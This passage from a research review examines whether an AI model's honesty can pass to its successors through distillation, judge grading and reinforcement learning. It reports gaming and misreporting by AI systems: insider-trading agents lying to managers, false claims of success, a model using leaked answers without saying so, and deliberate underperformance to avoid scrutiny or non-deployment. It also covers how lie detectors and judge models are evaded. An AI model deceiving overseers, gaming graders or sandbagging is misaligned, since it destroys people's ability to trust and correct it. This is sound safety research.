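The study's headline result, a fall from 80% to 3%, comes from this condition with a system prompt that tells the agents to be honest and obey the law. SFT alone had already reduced that figure to 12%.

Much of the improvement came from agents that didn't trade and so had nothing to lie about. That is better conduct, but it isn't honesty. Among teams that did trade, the share that misreported the reason fell only from about 91% to 84% after SFT and 83% after distillation. The share that were still deceiving the manager after the follow-up question fell further, from 91% to 78% and then 62%. So the teams' written reports became hardly more honest, but the agents became readier to confess when somebody asked. This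 fits the training data, part of which consists of confessions under questioning. Single agents improved on both counts, and the share of their trades with a misleading report fell from 91% to 65%. (These percentages may understate the gain in honesty, since the runs in which an agent still trades after honesty training are probably the less honest ones.)

Capability fell only slightly. On three standard tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, 11 of the 21 scores stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, and the largest drop was 3.2 points. Those tests would not detect whether a model had started confessing to things it hadn't done, which is a real risk with a dataset full of admissions.

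### What did the teacher add?

The students had already trained on the same honesty data as their teachers, so it isn't obvious what a teacher could add. To test whether the students had simply needed more examples, Onyame and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on all 19,800 examples by SFT and compared it with the distilled version under the threat of closure. Persistent deception by teams was 28% after the original 10,000 examples, 26% after 19,800, and 7% after distillation, so extra data of the same kind doesn't explain the gain.

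This comparison covers only one model, and its teacher was another copy of Llama-3.1-8B, so it doesn't show whether a small model can pass honesty to a larger one. The results for the larger students are more relevant. For single agents running Llama-3.3-70B, SFT barely changed persistent deception (23.5% before, 23.8% after), but distillation from the 8-billion-parameter teacher cut it to 7.0%. For teams running Gemma 3 27B, it fell from 62.9% to 26.5% after SFT and to 3.8% after distillation. Onyame and colleagues write that distillation improved on SFT for all seven models in both settings, but in their own figures, teams running the smaller DeepSeek model did slightly worse with distillation (11.7%) than with SFT (10.8%).

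One possible explanation is that the teachers had absorbed the dataset more thoroughly, because SFT had adjusted all of their weights but only a small add-on in the students. Another is that correcting a student on its own text works better than showing it text from another source. In either case, the honesty originally came from the dataset, and the teacher was a good way of getting it into the student.

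A third possibility is that distillation would have helped even with an ordinary teacher. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation from a suitable teacher improved students' reasoning even when the teacher failed every training problem, while an unsuitable teacher didn't help even when it solved them all. The researchers think the student learns where to be confident and where to be uncertain, more than the right answers. The experiments measured reasoning rather than honesty, but they show that improvement after distillation doesn't prove the student learned what the teacher was chosen for.

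The trading study by Onyame and colleagues has no teacher without honesty training, which would be the obvious control. Every student also receives its own honesty training, so the study doesn't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the teacher. An earlier study, *Generalizing Trust* (2025), made that separation for fairness, privacy and robustness. It trained one ordinary strong model only on the labels of a weak model that had one of these properties. Another strong model learned from the same kind of labels but also received its own training for the property. The trading study also gives no scores for the teachers on the trading task, so readers can't calculate a transfer ratio.

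Still, the teachers' honesty probably mattered. The formula above pulls a student towards whatever the teacher would write, so a teacher inclined to deny everything would pull it towards denial. A weak teacher's lapses might carry over too. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which introduced the idea of training strong models on weaker ones' labels, found that in many cases students agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which can only happen if they copy some of its errors.

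### The teacher sets where a trait spreads, and the data set how much

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained teacher models to behave badly, measured how much of this behaviour their students picked up, and then tried to undo it with a good teacher. The training data covers three domains (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). Each of the 12 combinations has 4,100 prompts, each with a good and a bad response. For example, when a user who feels well asks about stopping an antidepressant, the bad response is to stop, and the good one is to see the prescribing doctor first. When the task is to summarise a passage about the dangers of holding too much of an employer's stock, the bad summary recommends doing so as a way to build wealth.

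A judge model scored each response from 0 to 100 for alignment (defined as being safe, truthful and helpful) and separately for coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. On a sample of 400 responses, the judge agreed with a human annotator 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the task.

Askin and colleagues made each teacher by fine-tuning a chat model on the bad responses from one cell. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trained on 240 everyday prompts covering 29 topics. Askin and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses with two kinds of distillation. In on-policy distillation, the teacher supplied only the probability of each token the student had chosen. In full-distribution distillation, the student trained on the teacher's responses but matched the teacher's probabilities for every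 possible next token.

For SFT and full-distribution distillation, a filter removed every response that scored below 60 on alignment or coherence. The table shows the percentage of misaligned responses, averaged over all 12 teachers and 12 cells.

| Model | Teacher | SFT | On-policy distillation | Full-distribution distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8 | 27.1 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 29.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
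| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.5 | 36.0 |

On-policy distillation passed on more of the trait than SFT did, even though the student never saw the teacher's writing. Askin and colleagues tested whether the student was only amplifying its own occasional bad responses by deleting those responses before the student could learn from them. The result barely changed (for Llama, 39.6% with the filter and 39.3% without). A developer therefore can't make a bad teacher safe by inspecting the text, and the same mechanism lets a good teacher influence a successor without writing anything for it.

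The misalignment spread unevenly. After learning from a teacher that was bad at medical tutoring, a Qwen student gave misaligned responses to 75% of requests for medical advice and 45% of requests for finance tutoring, but only 26% of requests for sports summaries. In general, changing the task reduced the spread more than changing the subject. The same was true in an artificial world of made-up symbols, where Askin and colleagues could set exactly how similar the tasks and subjects were. Misalignment there also spread more widely on tasks the model had learned well. If honesty spreads the same way, a student that learns to answer medical questions honestly may well be honest about finance too, but less reliably honest when it writes a summary.

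To separate the teacher's effect from that of the data, Askin and colleagues had one bad model write the responses and another, the teacher, supply the probabilities. The teacher determined where the trait appeared. When the medical tutoring model supplied probabilities for text by a model trained to write bad sports summaries, the student's pattern of misconduct was almost the same as before. When the two models swapped roles, misaligned responses to medical tutoring requests fell from 61.5% to 5%.

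The training text determined how much of it came through. On four of the cells, the original Llama model gave misaligned responses 6.7% of the time and the bad teachers 83.3%. After full-distribution distillation on everyday prompts, the students reached 71.5%, which is a transfer ratio of

(71.5 − 6.7) / (83.3 − 6.7) ≈ 0.85

When the prompts were 7,500 mathematics problems instead, the students reached only 31.8%, a ratio of about 0.33, despite having far more text to learn from. Mathematics probably gives a teacher fewer chances to write anything its student wouldn't. In a smaller run, students trained on the dataset's own correct solutions, which no bad model had written, reached 21.8%.

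This is weaker evidence about honesty than the trading study. The score doesn't separate dangerous answers from dishonest ones, and nobody checked what the models believed. Some of the bad responses look like lies, because the original chat models seldom gave such advice and presumably had learned that it was bad. The bad summaries are closest to dishonesty, because the model omits warnings that appear in the passage it was given. The teacher and student also always started from the same weights, so the results may not apply to a successor pretrained from scratch.

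### Building good traits into Gemini

The third test comes from an informal June 2026 post, *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, in which Google DeepMind describes training Gemini 3 Flash on text that a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had written to illustrate a short list of good traits. The post doesn't include the full list, but its examples include appropriate agency, which covers knowing when to ask for clarification, and holding to a view when the user expresses a different one. The second trait comes close to honesty, because a model that pretends to agree with a user to please them is asserting something it doesn't believe.

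Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two kinds of text. The first resembled material from the web, such as Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers, and described a world in which Gemini has these traits. The second was chat data, for which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a situation that would test a trait, answered it while its system prompt described that trait, and rewrote the answer in a separate conversation. DeepMind then removed the system prompt, so the student trained only on the behaviour.

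Each chat was a single exchange in which a user wanted difficult advice, and DeepMind chose tests that looked very different. In one, the model played a therapist while another model, posing as a client, tried to get it to endorse delusions. Another measured whether the model broke rules to meet a performance target, and a third measured whether it leaked information when its autonomy was threatened. In the fourth, an auditor model spent five turns trying to make the tested model violate a particular trait.

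Training on the chats improved all four results, by amounts DeepMind describes as mild to significant. The web-style documents improved most of them and often added to the effect of the chats. Capability stayed about the same. Anthropic got a similar result using documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably.

None of these tests measures how often a model lies, although endorsing a client's delusion would often be a lie. Early models trained on the web-style documents got better at naming the traits when asked about important values, but they didn't reliably show the traits in conversation. A successor could similarly learn that it is supposed to be honest, and then falsely describe itself as honest.

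Training on the chats also had unintended effects. In an early attempt, Google DeepMind included many examples of the model asking for clarification, each of them reasonable, and the model began asking for clarification of questions like "What is 1+1?". Some models also got worse at using tools because the chats contained no tool calls. DeepMind warns that this can be mistaken for good behaviour in the test of rule-breaking, since a model that can't use a tool may invent a reason for not using it and score well partly because of that invention.

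A reader of the post on LessWrong raised the more basic objection that training on pleasant text about a pleasant AI might teach a model to keep producing such text whatever it was doing, even while it hacked its monitoring. Two of the tests are evidence against the simplest version of this, because they measure what the model does with tools. But the tests don't rule out a model that behaves well only in tests and describes itself favorably everywhere.

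### Do good traits pass as easily as bad ones?

In Askin and colleagues' experiments, good behaviour passed on more completely than bad. When they took students they had already made bad and distilled them from the original chat model on everyday prompts, misaligned responses fell from 75.3% to 0.4% for Llama and from 70.1% to 0.6% for Qwen. The students recovered almost as well (to 3.3% and 0.4%) when the training text was 800 of the responses that had made them bad, with the good teacher supplying the probabilities. SFT and on-policy distillation also brought students back close to the original model's level. But students of bad teachers never became as bad as their teachers on average.

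But the two directions were not equally hard. The good teacher was the student's own former self. The student only had to undo a short round of fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad response, and its original safety training was probably still mostly intact. Askin and colleagues suggest this explanation, and add that everyday prompts may be better at carrying good behaviour. They also filtered only the bad teachers' responses, but that can't be the main reason for the difference, because unfiltered on-policy distillation from a bad teacher still fell short.

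A fairer comparison would train two students from the same starting point in opposite directions, and Tang and Yen's study of harm avoidance comes close to that. Their harm-avoiding teacher scored 6 percentage points above the unaltered teacher, and its students scored 7 to 13 points above the unaltered teacher's students. Their harm-accepting teacher scored 26 points below the unaltered teacher, and its students scored 6 to 17 points below the unaltered teacher's students. Relative to the change in the teacher, the students again picked up more of the good trait. This is only a hint, because there were three pairs of students and scores differed by several points between random seeds. The study also measured willingness to risk injuries, not honesty. Still, it gives no reason to think that good traits are inherently harder to pass on.

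None of these studies quite attempted to create honesty in a model that never had any. The students in the trading study were finished chat models that already had some honesty. Before the extra training, single agents with the ethical system prompt persistently deceived the manager in only 7% of runs. Self-report fine-tuning also began with a finished chat model, GPT-4.1. DeepMind generally started from a pretrained Gemini, which is closer to starting without honesty, but it mixed in Gemini's ordinary chat data and didn't measure honesty separately. The small pretrained Llama stopped denying events in Xinjiang after training on an honest teacher's answers, but it may have learned only the facts.

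A successor built on its predecessor's weights is in much the same position as Askin and colleagues' student models. A little distillation from the predecessor could well restore honesty that an update had damaged, but a new model fresh from pretraining has no earlier honest version to restore.

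## What happens when the predecessor grades the successor?

A predecessor can also influence a new model by grading its responses. A judge model usually gives each response a single grade, whereas the teacher in on-policy distillation scores every token. The effect on the successor therefore depends on what the judge detects in the response.

### From a verdict to a change in the weights

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) is the usual starting point for this kind of training. Anthropic wanted to train a helpful, honest and harmless assistant without human labels marking responses as harmful. People wrote a short list of principles, and a model used them to choose between pairs of responses, replacing human choices. Anthropic wanted AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, including ones that match or exceed people at some tasks. It still uses a more developed version of the method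 to produce rankings that can be used to train later Claude models.

To train on comparisons, a developer typically fits a *reward model*, which scores responses so that preferred ones score higher. Asking the judge for a score directly is simpler. One baseline in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a judge's rating of each response from 1 to 10, rescaled to between 0 and 1, as the reward.

Suppose a successor answers the same prompt four times and receives scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, compares each score with the group's average of 0.5, so the first response is 0.4 above average and the last two are 0.2 below. Training then makes the first response more likely and the last two less likely. If the first response scored well partly because it falsely claimed to have tested its code, training makes that claim more likely too.

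A model can also grade its own work instead of being graded by a predecessor. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that does this for tasks no program can check, using written criteria, while also being trained to grade better. The paper reports robust scoring from only a small number of human annotations. But a model that overlooks a mistake while writing may well overlook it again while grading.

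### When lying pays

An honest judge gives grades that match what it believes about a response, but those beliefs can be wrong, so its grades can still reward a successor for dishonesty or penalize it for honesty. If the successor reports that all ten tests passed when one failed, and the judge sees only the report, the judge may give it full marks. If the judge has the wrong date for a battle and the successor gives the right one, the successor loses reward for saying what it believes.

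A simple model shows when this makes lying worthwhile. Suppose an undetected lie gains *B* compared with telling the truth, a detected lie costs *P*, and the judge detects a share *d* of lies. The average gain from lying is

(1 − *d*)*B* − *dP*

which is positive when

*d* < *B* / (*B* + *P*)

With *B* = 1 and *P* = 3, the threshold is 1/4, so lying pays if the judge detects fewer than 25% of lies.

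| Lies detected | Average gain from lying |
|---|---|
| 60% | −1.4 |
| 40% | −0.6 |
| 25% | 0 |
| 10% | +0.6 |

A judge might start at the top of this table because the successor's lies are clumsy at first. As the successor gets better at writing long programs and plausible reports, the judge detects fewer of its lies. Once the judge detects less than 25% of them, its grading starts to encourage lying instead of discouraging it, even though the judge is as honest as before and applies the same standards.

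A developer could lower the threshold by raising the penalty. With *P* = 9, it falls to 10%. But judges also flag some honest responses as lies, and a higher penalty punishes those mistakes more heavily. If the judge wrongly flags a share *f* of honest responses, and each receives the same penalty *P*, the threshold becomes (*B* + *fP*) / (*B* + *P*), which is 19% when *P* = 9 and *f* = 10%. No penalty can bring the threshold below *f*, because a judge that flags truths as often as lies gives the successor no reason to prefer the truth.

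The model also treats *d* as fixed, but some lies are much easier to catch than others, and reinforcement learning can find the ones that go undetected by trial and error. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested how much this matters in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Their dataset has about 65,000 prompts that give an assistant some facts and then ask about them. In one, an app has recommended age-inappropriate content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The honest response describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. As with the insider tip, the facts are in the prompt, so a false answer is probably a lie.

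Cundy and Gleave used a detector that reads a model's internal activity, not a judge model that reads its text. They deliberately labelled the training data to favour undetected lies over the truth, and the truth over detected lies. The student was Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model that already had some honesty training. With GRPO, it lied in over 85% of its responses when the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies, because it shifted to lies the detector missed. In one case, a detector that caught 57% of lies produced a student that lied 93% of the time, while one that caught 95% produced a student that lied 8% of the time.

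Two changes made the students more honest. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the student on fixed pairs of better and worse responses and doesn't let it experiment. Students trained this way lied in under 25% of responses at realistic detection rates. The other was a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model. When the detector caught about 68% of lies, a strong enough penalty brought lying close to zero, whereas with a weak one about 90% of responses were undetected lies. This suggests that honesty a successor already has can make up for some of its judge's failures to catch lies, provided that training keeps the successor close to its starting model.

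### What judge models miss

Whether current judges are good enough depends on the kind of lie, and they do badly with agents that falsely claim to have finished a task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five judge models on records of agents at work, using several sets of instructions. It measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen false claim of success more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. On the benchmark tau2-bench, no judge exceeded 0.65, even with a full description of what the task required.

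The comparison between false successes and honest failures is more worrying. The agent fails in both cases but admits it only in the second. The judges' scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.30, well below chance, because they usually rated the honest failure as the more obvious failure. If a developer used those ratings as a reward, an agent that failed would usually get a higher reward by claiming success. On a second benchmark, AppWorld, the judges saw only a list of the agent's actions. GPT-4o scored 0.394, which rose to 0.537 with a checklist that included the rule that an agent which only reads data cannot have completed a task that involves changing data. A Llama judge did worse with the same hint.

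Part of the trouble may be that judges generally lean towards accepting answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), about 60–65% of the three best small judges' errors were wrong answers that they accepted as correct. This finding concerns accuracy, but a judge that accepts mistakes will probably accept lies as well.

Reward models can also penalise honest doubt. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared wrong answers given plainly with wrong answers that expressed uncertainty. A good grader should score the uncertain ones higher, but every reward model tested scored the plain ones higher. When correct answers expressed uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy at picking them over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an earlier finding that adding a higher confidence figure to an otherwise identical response raises its score. A successor trained on such rewards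 would learn to sound sure whether or not it was, like the student that copies a better-informed teacher's confident answers. A method proposed in *One Bias After Another* reduced the bias in all the models, so grading by machine doesn't have to be this biased.

The evidence that judges reward flattery is thinner. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) mentions that models can become overly agreeable when preference signals are too strong, but it doesn't show that those signals came from a judge model. The evidence on concealment is better. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used pairs of responses that reached the same answer after a cue in the prompt had swayed the model, but only one response in each pair admitted the cue's influence. GPT-4o, standing in for a reward model, preferred the response that hid the influence 63% to 71%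 of the time, depending on which model had written the pair. GPT-4o was told to reward responses that followed the user's instructions, and it may have marked down the candid ones for admitting a bias, but the incentive to conceal would be the same.

A predecessor may also give too high a grade to a successor that resembles it. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four model families compare responses by other models, some from the judge's own family, but never the judge's own responses. A Qwen judge might prefer Qwen's responses because they are better, so the study tested whether those responses did better with the Qwen judge than with the other three judges. All four judges favoured their own family in this way, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and 6.7 on average. For example, the Yi judge gave Yi's responses 49.7% of the available support, and the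 other judges gave them 42.1%.

Familiarity probably explains much of this favouritism. Each token of a response from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge as a token from another family, and accounting for predictability shrank the estimated favouritism by 61%. Awuni and colleagues rightly don't treat this as proof of the cause. Hiding who wrote a response therefore does little to reduce the bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every medical judge model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that concealing the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

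This favouritism isn't specific to honesty, but a successor trained on its predecessor's writing would probably sound familiar to that predecessor, which might then let pass a false claim that an unrelated judge would mark down. Using judges from different model families would help with this bias, but not with errors the judges share. Even a mixed panel can be inconsistent. In more than half of Awuni and colleagues' comparisons, the judge picked a different winner when the same two responses appeared in the opposite order.

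### When nobody grades honesty

A grader can also leave honesty out of the score. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle of reaching a target using four given numbers. A program rewarded correct solutions. The model had already learned to report its failures, but doing so did not affect the reward.

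The 20 trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. The share admitted had been 68% before this training, and ten runs ended above that level and ten below. Whether unrewarded honest reporting rose or fell was a matter of chance, and differences as small as rounding could affect it. When Feng and colleagues kept the random seed and the data the same and changed only how the computer split up its calculations, the share of failures admitted still varied from 19% to 85%.

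A model that doesn't admit a failure may be lying, but it may also have missed the error or stopped without comment. Across the 20 runs, models falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of failures. A developer who finds one successor candid about its failures can't assume that another trained the same way will be too. The remedy that worked for Cundy and Gleave, penalising drift from the starting model on failed attempts, also worked here. It made reporting much more consistent, but the small models then solved fewer puzzles.

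### Paying for a confession

OpenAI's work on confessions, first described in December 2025, rewards honesty separately. After the model answers, a further message prompts it to write a report. The report lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores only the report's completeness and accuracy. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives another for the admission.

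Confessions mainly change *B* in the condition for lying. In ordinary training, a false claim of success earns more reward than an admission of failure. In a confession, an honest admission can earn full reward. If the judge accepted every honest confession, a false one would gain nothing even when undetected, so *B* would be zero and any chance of detection would make honesty the better choice. Real judges sometimes reject honest confessions. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that a false confession fools half the time. Honesty still earns more on average if that judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time. This should be easy to achieve, because a model that cheated can point to the exact place where it did so, and the judge then only has to check that claim instead of searching the whole answer for faults.

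OpenAI tested this reasoning with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write texts, such as a chef's letter, in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to fool the judge by printing "(12)" after a sentence that wasn't 12 words long, and the judge graded the answers less accurately as training went on. The same judge graded the confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. This is the most encouraging result in this area for a predecessor grading a more capable successor, because the judge was too weak to find the problem on its own but could recognise it once the model pointed it out.

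In OpenAI's tests designed to provoke misconduct, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This headline figure is, as OpenAI words it, a share of all cases, not just those with a violation. If the model had broken instructions in a fifth of all cases, for example, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed. OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed, which would make those reports inaccurate but not dishonest.

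The January 2026 follow-up used a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, it became more likely to report that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it wasn't sure. When it hadn't misbehaved, training changed little. Results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), in which the model is told that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases, in which the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues treat these cases as a minor classification problem, but leaving out the motive could still mislead a reader.

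Barak and colleagues also tested whether a confession would help a monitor that normally reads a model's written reasoning. Monitors often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though the confession helped on some datasets. They note that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about but omit something nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI adds that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it, and that its experiments used relatively little computation and data.

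Like self-report fine-tuning, confession training avoids borrowed self-reports, but the model may be honest only in the confession. OpenAI found that models reveal things in a confession that they conceal in the answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the two completely by putting the honest persona in an add-on that is switched off during ordinary work. Training the persona therefore can't harm the model's other abilities, but it also can't make the ordinary answers more honest.

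### Testing the finished successor

A predecessor that tests a successor before release faces many of the same problems. Anthropic checked Claude Mythos 5.1 for favouritism by asking it to grade records of bad behaviour, including misleading output, that were attributed either to Claude or to another company's model. It was only 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when the records were attributed to Claude, which suggests that the label has little effect on its grades. However, the test compares the same text under two labels, so it can't detect the favouritism towards familiar writing that Awuni and colleagues measured.

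*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign the model trained on it.

A tester that can look inside the successor is harder to fool. Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and had it study an early version of Mythos 5.1. In one conversation, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version won decisively "in my runs", although it could not run code. The tool's translations of its activity at that point described a made-up experiment, which suggests that the model knew the claim was false. In another conversation, the model gave sensible support to an emotionally dependent user, while the translations described the conversation as an exercise that someone was scoring.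 A judge reading only the text would have approved of the second conversation, but could not have told whether the model would behave as well without a grader.

Testers can also design tests where they already know the truth. Anthropic left the solutions to some coding tasks where the model could find them, such as in an earlier code change that someone had reversed, and checked whether the model told the user where its answer came from. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without saying so 70.1% of the time. The predecessor doesn't need to be smarter than the successor to grade this test, because it knows what an honest report would include.

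## Does later training for capability wear inherited honesty away?

After a model has learned honesty from its predecessor's data, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning on programming, mathematics and long computer tasks, where a program can often check the result. The reward normally depends on whether the task succeeded. The model's honesty about its work affects the reward only if the scoring covers it.

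### An incomplete test

Suppose a model has to write a program that reads dates in ten formats, but the automatic test covers only three of them. The model can open the test file, and it submits a short report with its program. In 20% of attempts, the program reads all ten formats and the model truthfully reports this. In 10%, the program reads only the three tested formats, but the model claims that all ten work. In the other 70%, the program fails on one of the tested formats and the model reports the failure. So at the start, 90% of the model's reports are honest.

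A pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.3. A simple update could multiply the probability of each kind of attempt by 1 + ½(reward − average), which is 1.35 for attempts that pass and 0.85 for those that fail.

| Attempt | Test | Before | After one update | After many updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full program, true report | Pass | 20% | 27% | 67% |
| Three formats only, false report | Pass | 10% | 13.5% | 33% |
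| Failed program, honest admission | Fail | 70% | 59.5% | 0% |

The lie grows as fast as the real solution because the test can't tell them apart, and it makes no difference to the update whether the model's honesty came from a predecessor or from anywhere else. (In the condition for when lying pays, this is the case in which the grader detects no lies at all.)

Inherited honesty does affect how often the model ends up lying. The final share of lies equals their share of the passing attempts at the start, which is 10 / (20 + 10), or a third. If the model had begun with false reports in only 1% of attempts, it would end at 1 / 21, about 5%. But on a harder task, which it solves in 1% of attempts and lies about in another 1%, it would end up lying half the time. This is a problem for capability training, which tends to concentrate on tasks a model can't yet do reliably.

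Testing all ten formats would remove the problem, since the three-format program would fail. Training would still not reward the model for admitting its remaining failures, and Feng and colleagues' puzzle experiments suggest that unrewarded admissions can become more or less frequent by chance.

### Traits that grow alongside the reward

The same bookkeeping works for any trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that one update changes the average level *T* of a trait by

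Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ωΔ*s*]

*s* is the amount of the trait in a response, and ω is the response's new probability divided by its old one. The first term is positive if training makes responses with the trait more likely. In the example, *s* is 1 for a lie and 0 otherwise, so the first term is 0.135 − 0.10 = 0.035, which is the 3.5 points in the table. This formula is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population.

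The second term covers traits for which the same response can score differently as the model changes. Soubki and colleagues set it to zero for traits a judge can read directly from the text, such as agreement with a user. It isn't zero for honesty in general, because the same sentence can be sincere at one point in training and a lie later, once the model has learned that it is false.

Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on agreement with users. They trained a very small Qwen chat model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt mentioned another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90%, and ran 100 updates with three random seeds for each setting. They then gave the model 512 questions with wrong suggestions and checked whether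 its answer changed when the suggestion did.

The model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion when the suggestions in training had been right at least half the time, but not when they had been right 10% or 25% of the time. This makes sense because a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time in a four-way choice carries no information. Unlike the incomplete test of date formats, the reward here had no flaw, but the model still learned an unwanted habit.

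This trait is sycophancy, which is dishonest only if the model knows better. A model this small may have learned that the other person was usually more reliable than its own arithmetic. Soubki and colleagues also point out that the formula accounts for changes between two saved versions of a model but doesn't forecast them. They suggest penalizing the unwanted trait in the reward. Doing this for lying would again require a grader that can detect lies.

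An experiment at Anthropic tested something closer to honesty. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor that investigates other models for hidden behaviours. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation on its own. One measured how concerning the target model's behaviour looked, and the other measured whether the auditor had found a behaviour that the researchers had planted. The auditor exploited both, either by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it hadn't established. When an auditor reports a finding it never made, it creates a false impression, even if the finding turns out to be right.

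Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target and reward the better one, and this method proved more robust. They also had to include targets with nothing to find, to keep the auditor from raising too many false alarms. With both changes, the auditor matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on their overall measure of auditing. So the dishonest reports came from particular rewards, and the researchers could train the same skill without those rewards. This also matters for succession because an auditor like this may be the predecessor that tests the next model.

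### How cheating spreads

Reward hacking doesn't always involve lying. A model that writes a program that handles only the tested formats, and openly says so, has exploited the test without deceiving anybody. But the two often go together, because a cheat gains little if the user knows about it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention a case from the system card for Claude Mythos. The model got unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

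A bigger concern is that a model that learns to cheat in training may also learn to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). As Højmark and colleagues summarise it, training on open reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training, because the models came to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from the task. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an Anthropic study from August 2026 similarly found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct. Misalignment is a broad label, and it is unclear from these summaries how much of the misconduct was lying.

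One countermeasure, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable. This should make the model less likely to learn to defy its instructions whenever doing so earns a reward. Højmark and colleagues describe the method as a partial fix that can leave unwanted behaviour.

Cheating that a model learns this way could also pass to successors trained on its outputs. Filtering visible cheating out of those outputs might not prevent this, since the chess cheating in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment passed to another model through number sequences alone.

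### Honest when the grader wants honesty

Alex Meinke, a co-author of the study by Højmark and colleagues, distinguishes reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts on that. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that sees how to rig a test but solves the task properly because it reasons that a grader would probably catch the cheating. That model is reward-seeking but has not hacked anything. An honest report written for the same reason would look like any other, but the model might not write it if it thought nobody would check.

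Højmark and colleagues looked for this in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They used four versions saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that targeted capability and included no safety training. They wanted to change what a model believes its grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changed to match. They didn't put the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test.

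Instead, they fine-tuned each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and training manuals. One copy learned that the grader rewards one thing and that another party, such as users or OpenAI's leaders, prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described both parties' preferences because a model given only the grader's might have inferred that users shared them, and followed the grader as a way of serving users. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

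Højmark and colleagues began with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Their preferences between two parties other than the grader changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

They then repeated the procedure with honesty in place of quotation marks. In the honesty test, a supervisor has the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, but the model can complete its coding task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

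| Version of o3 | Grader rewards task completion, OpenAI's leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, OpenAI's leaders want task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

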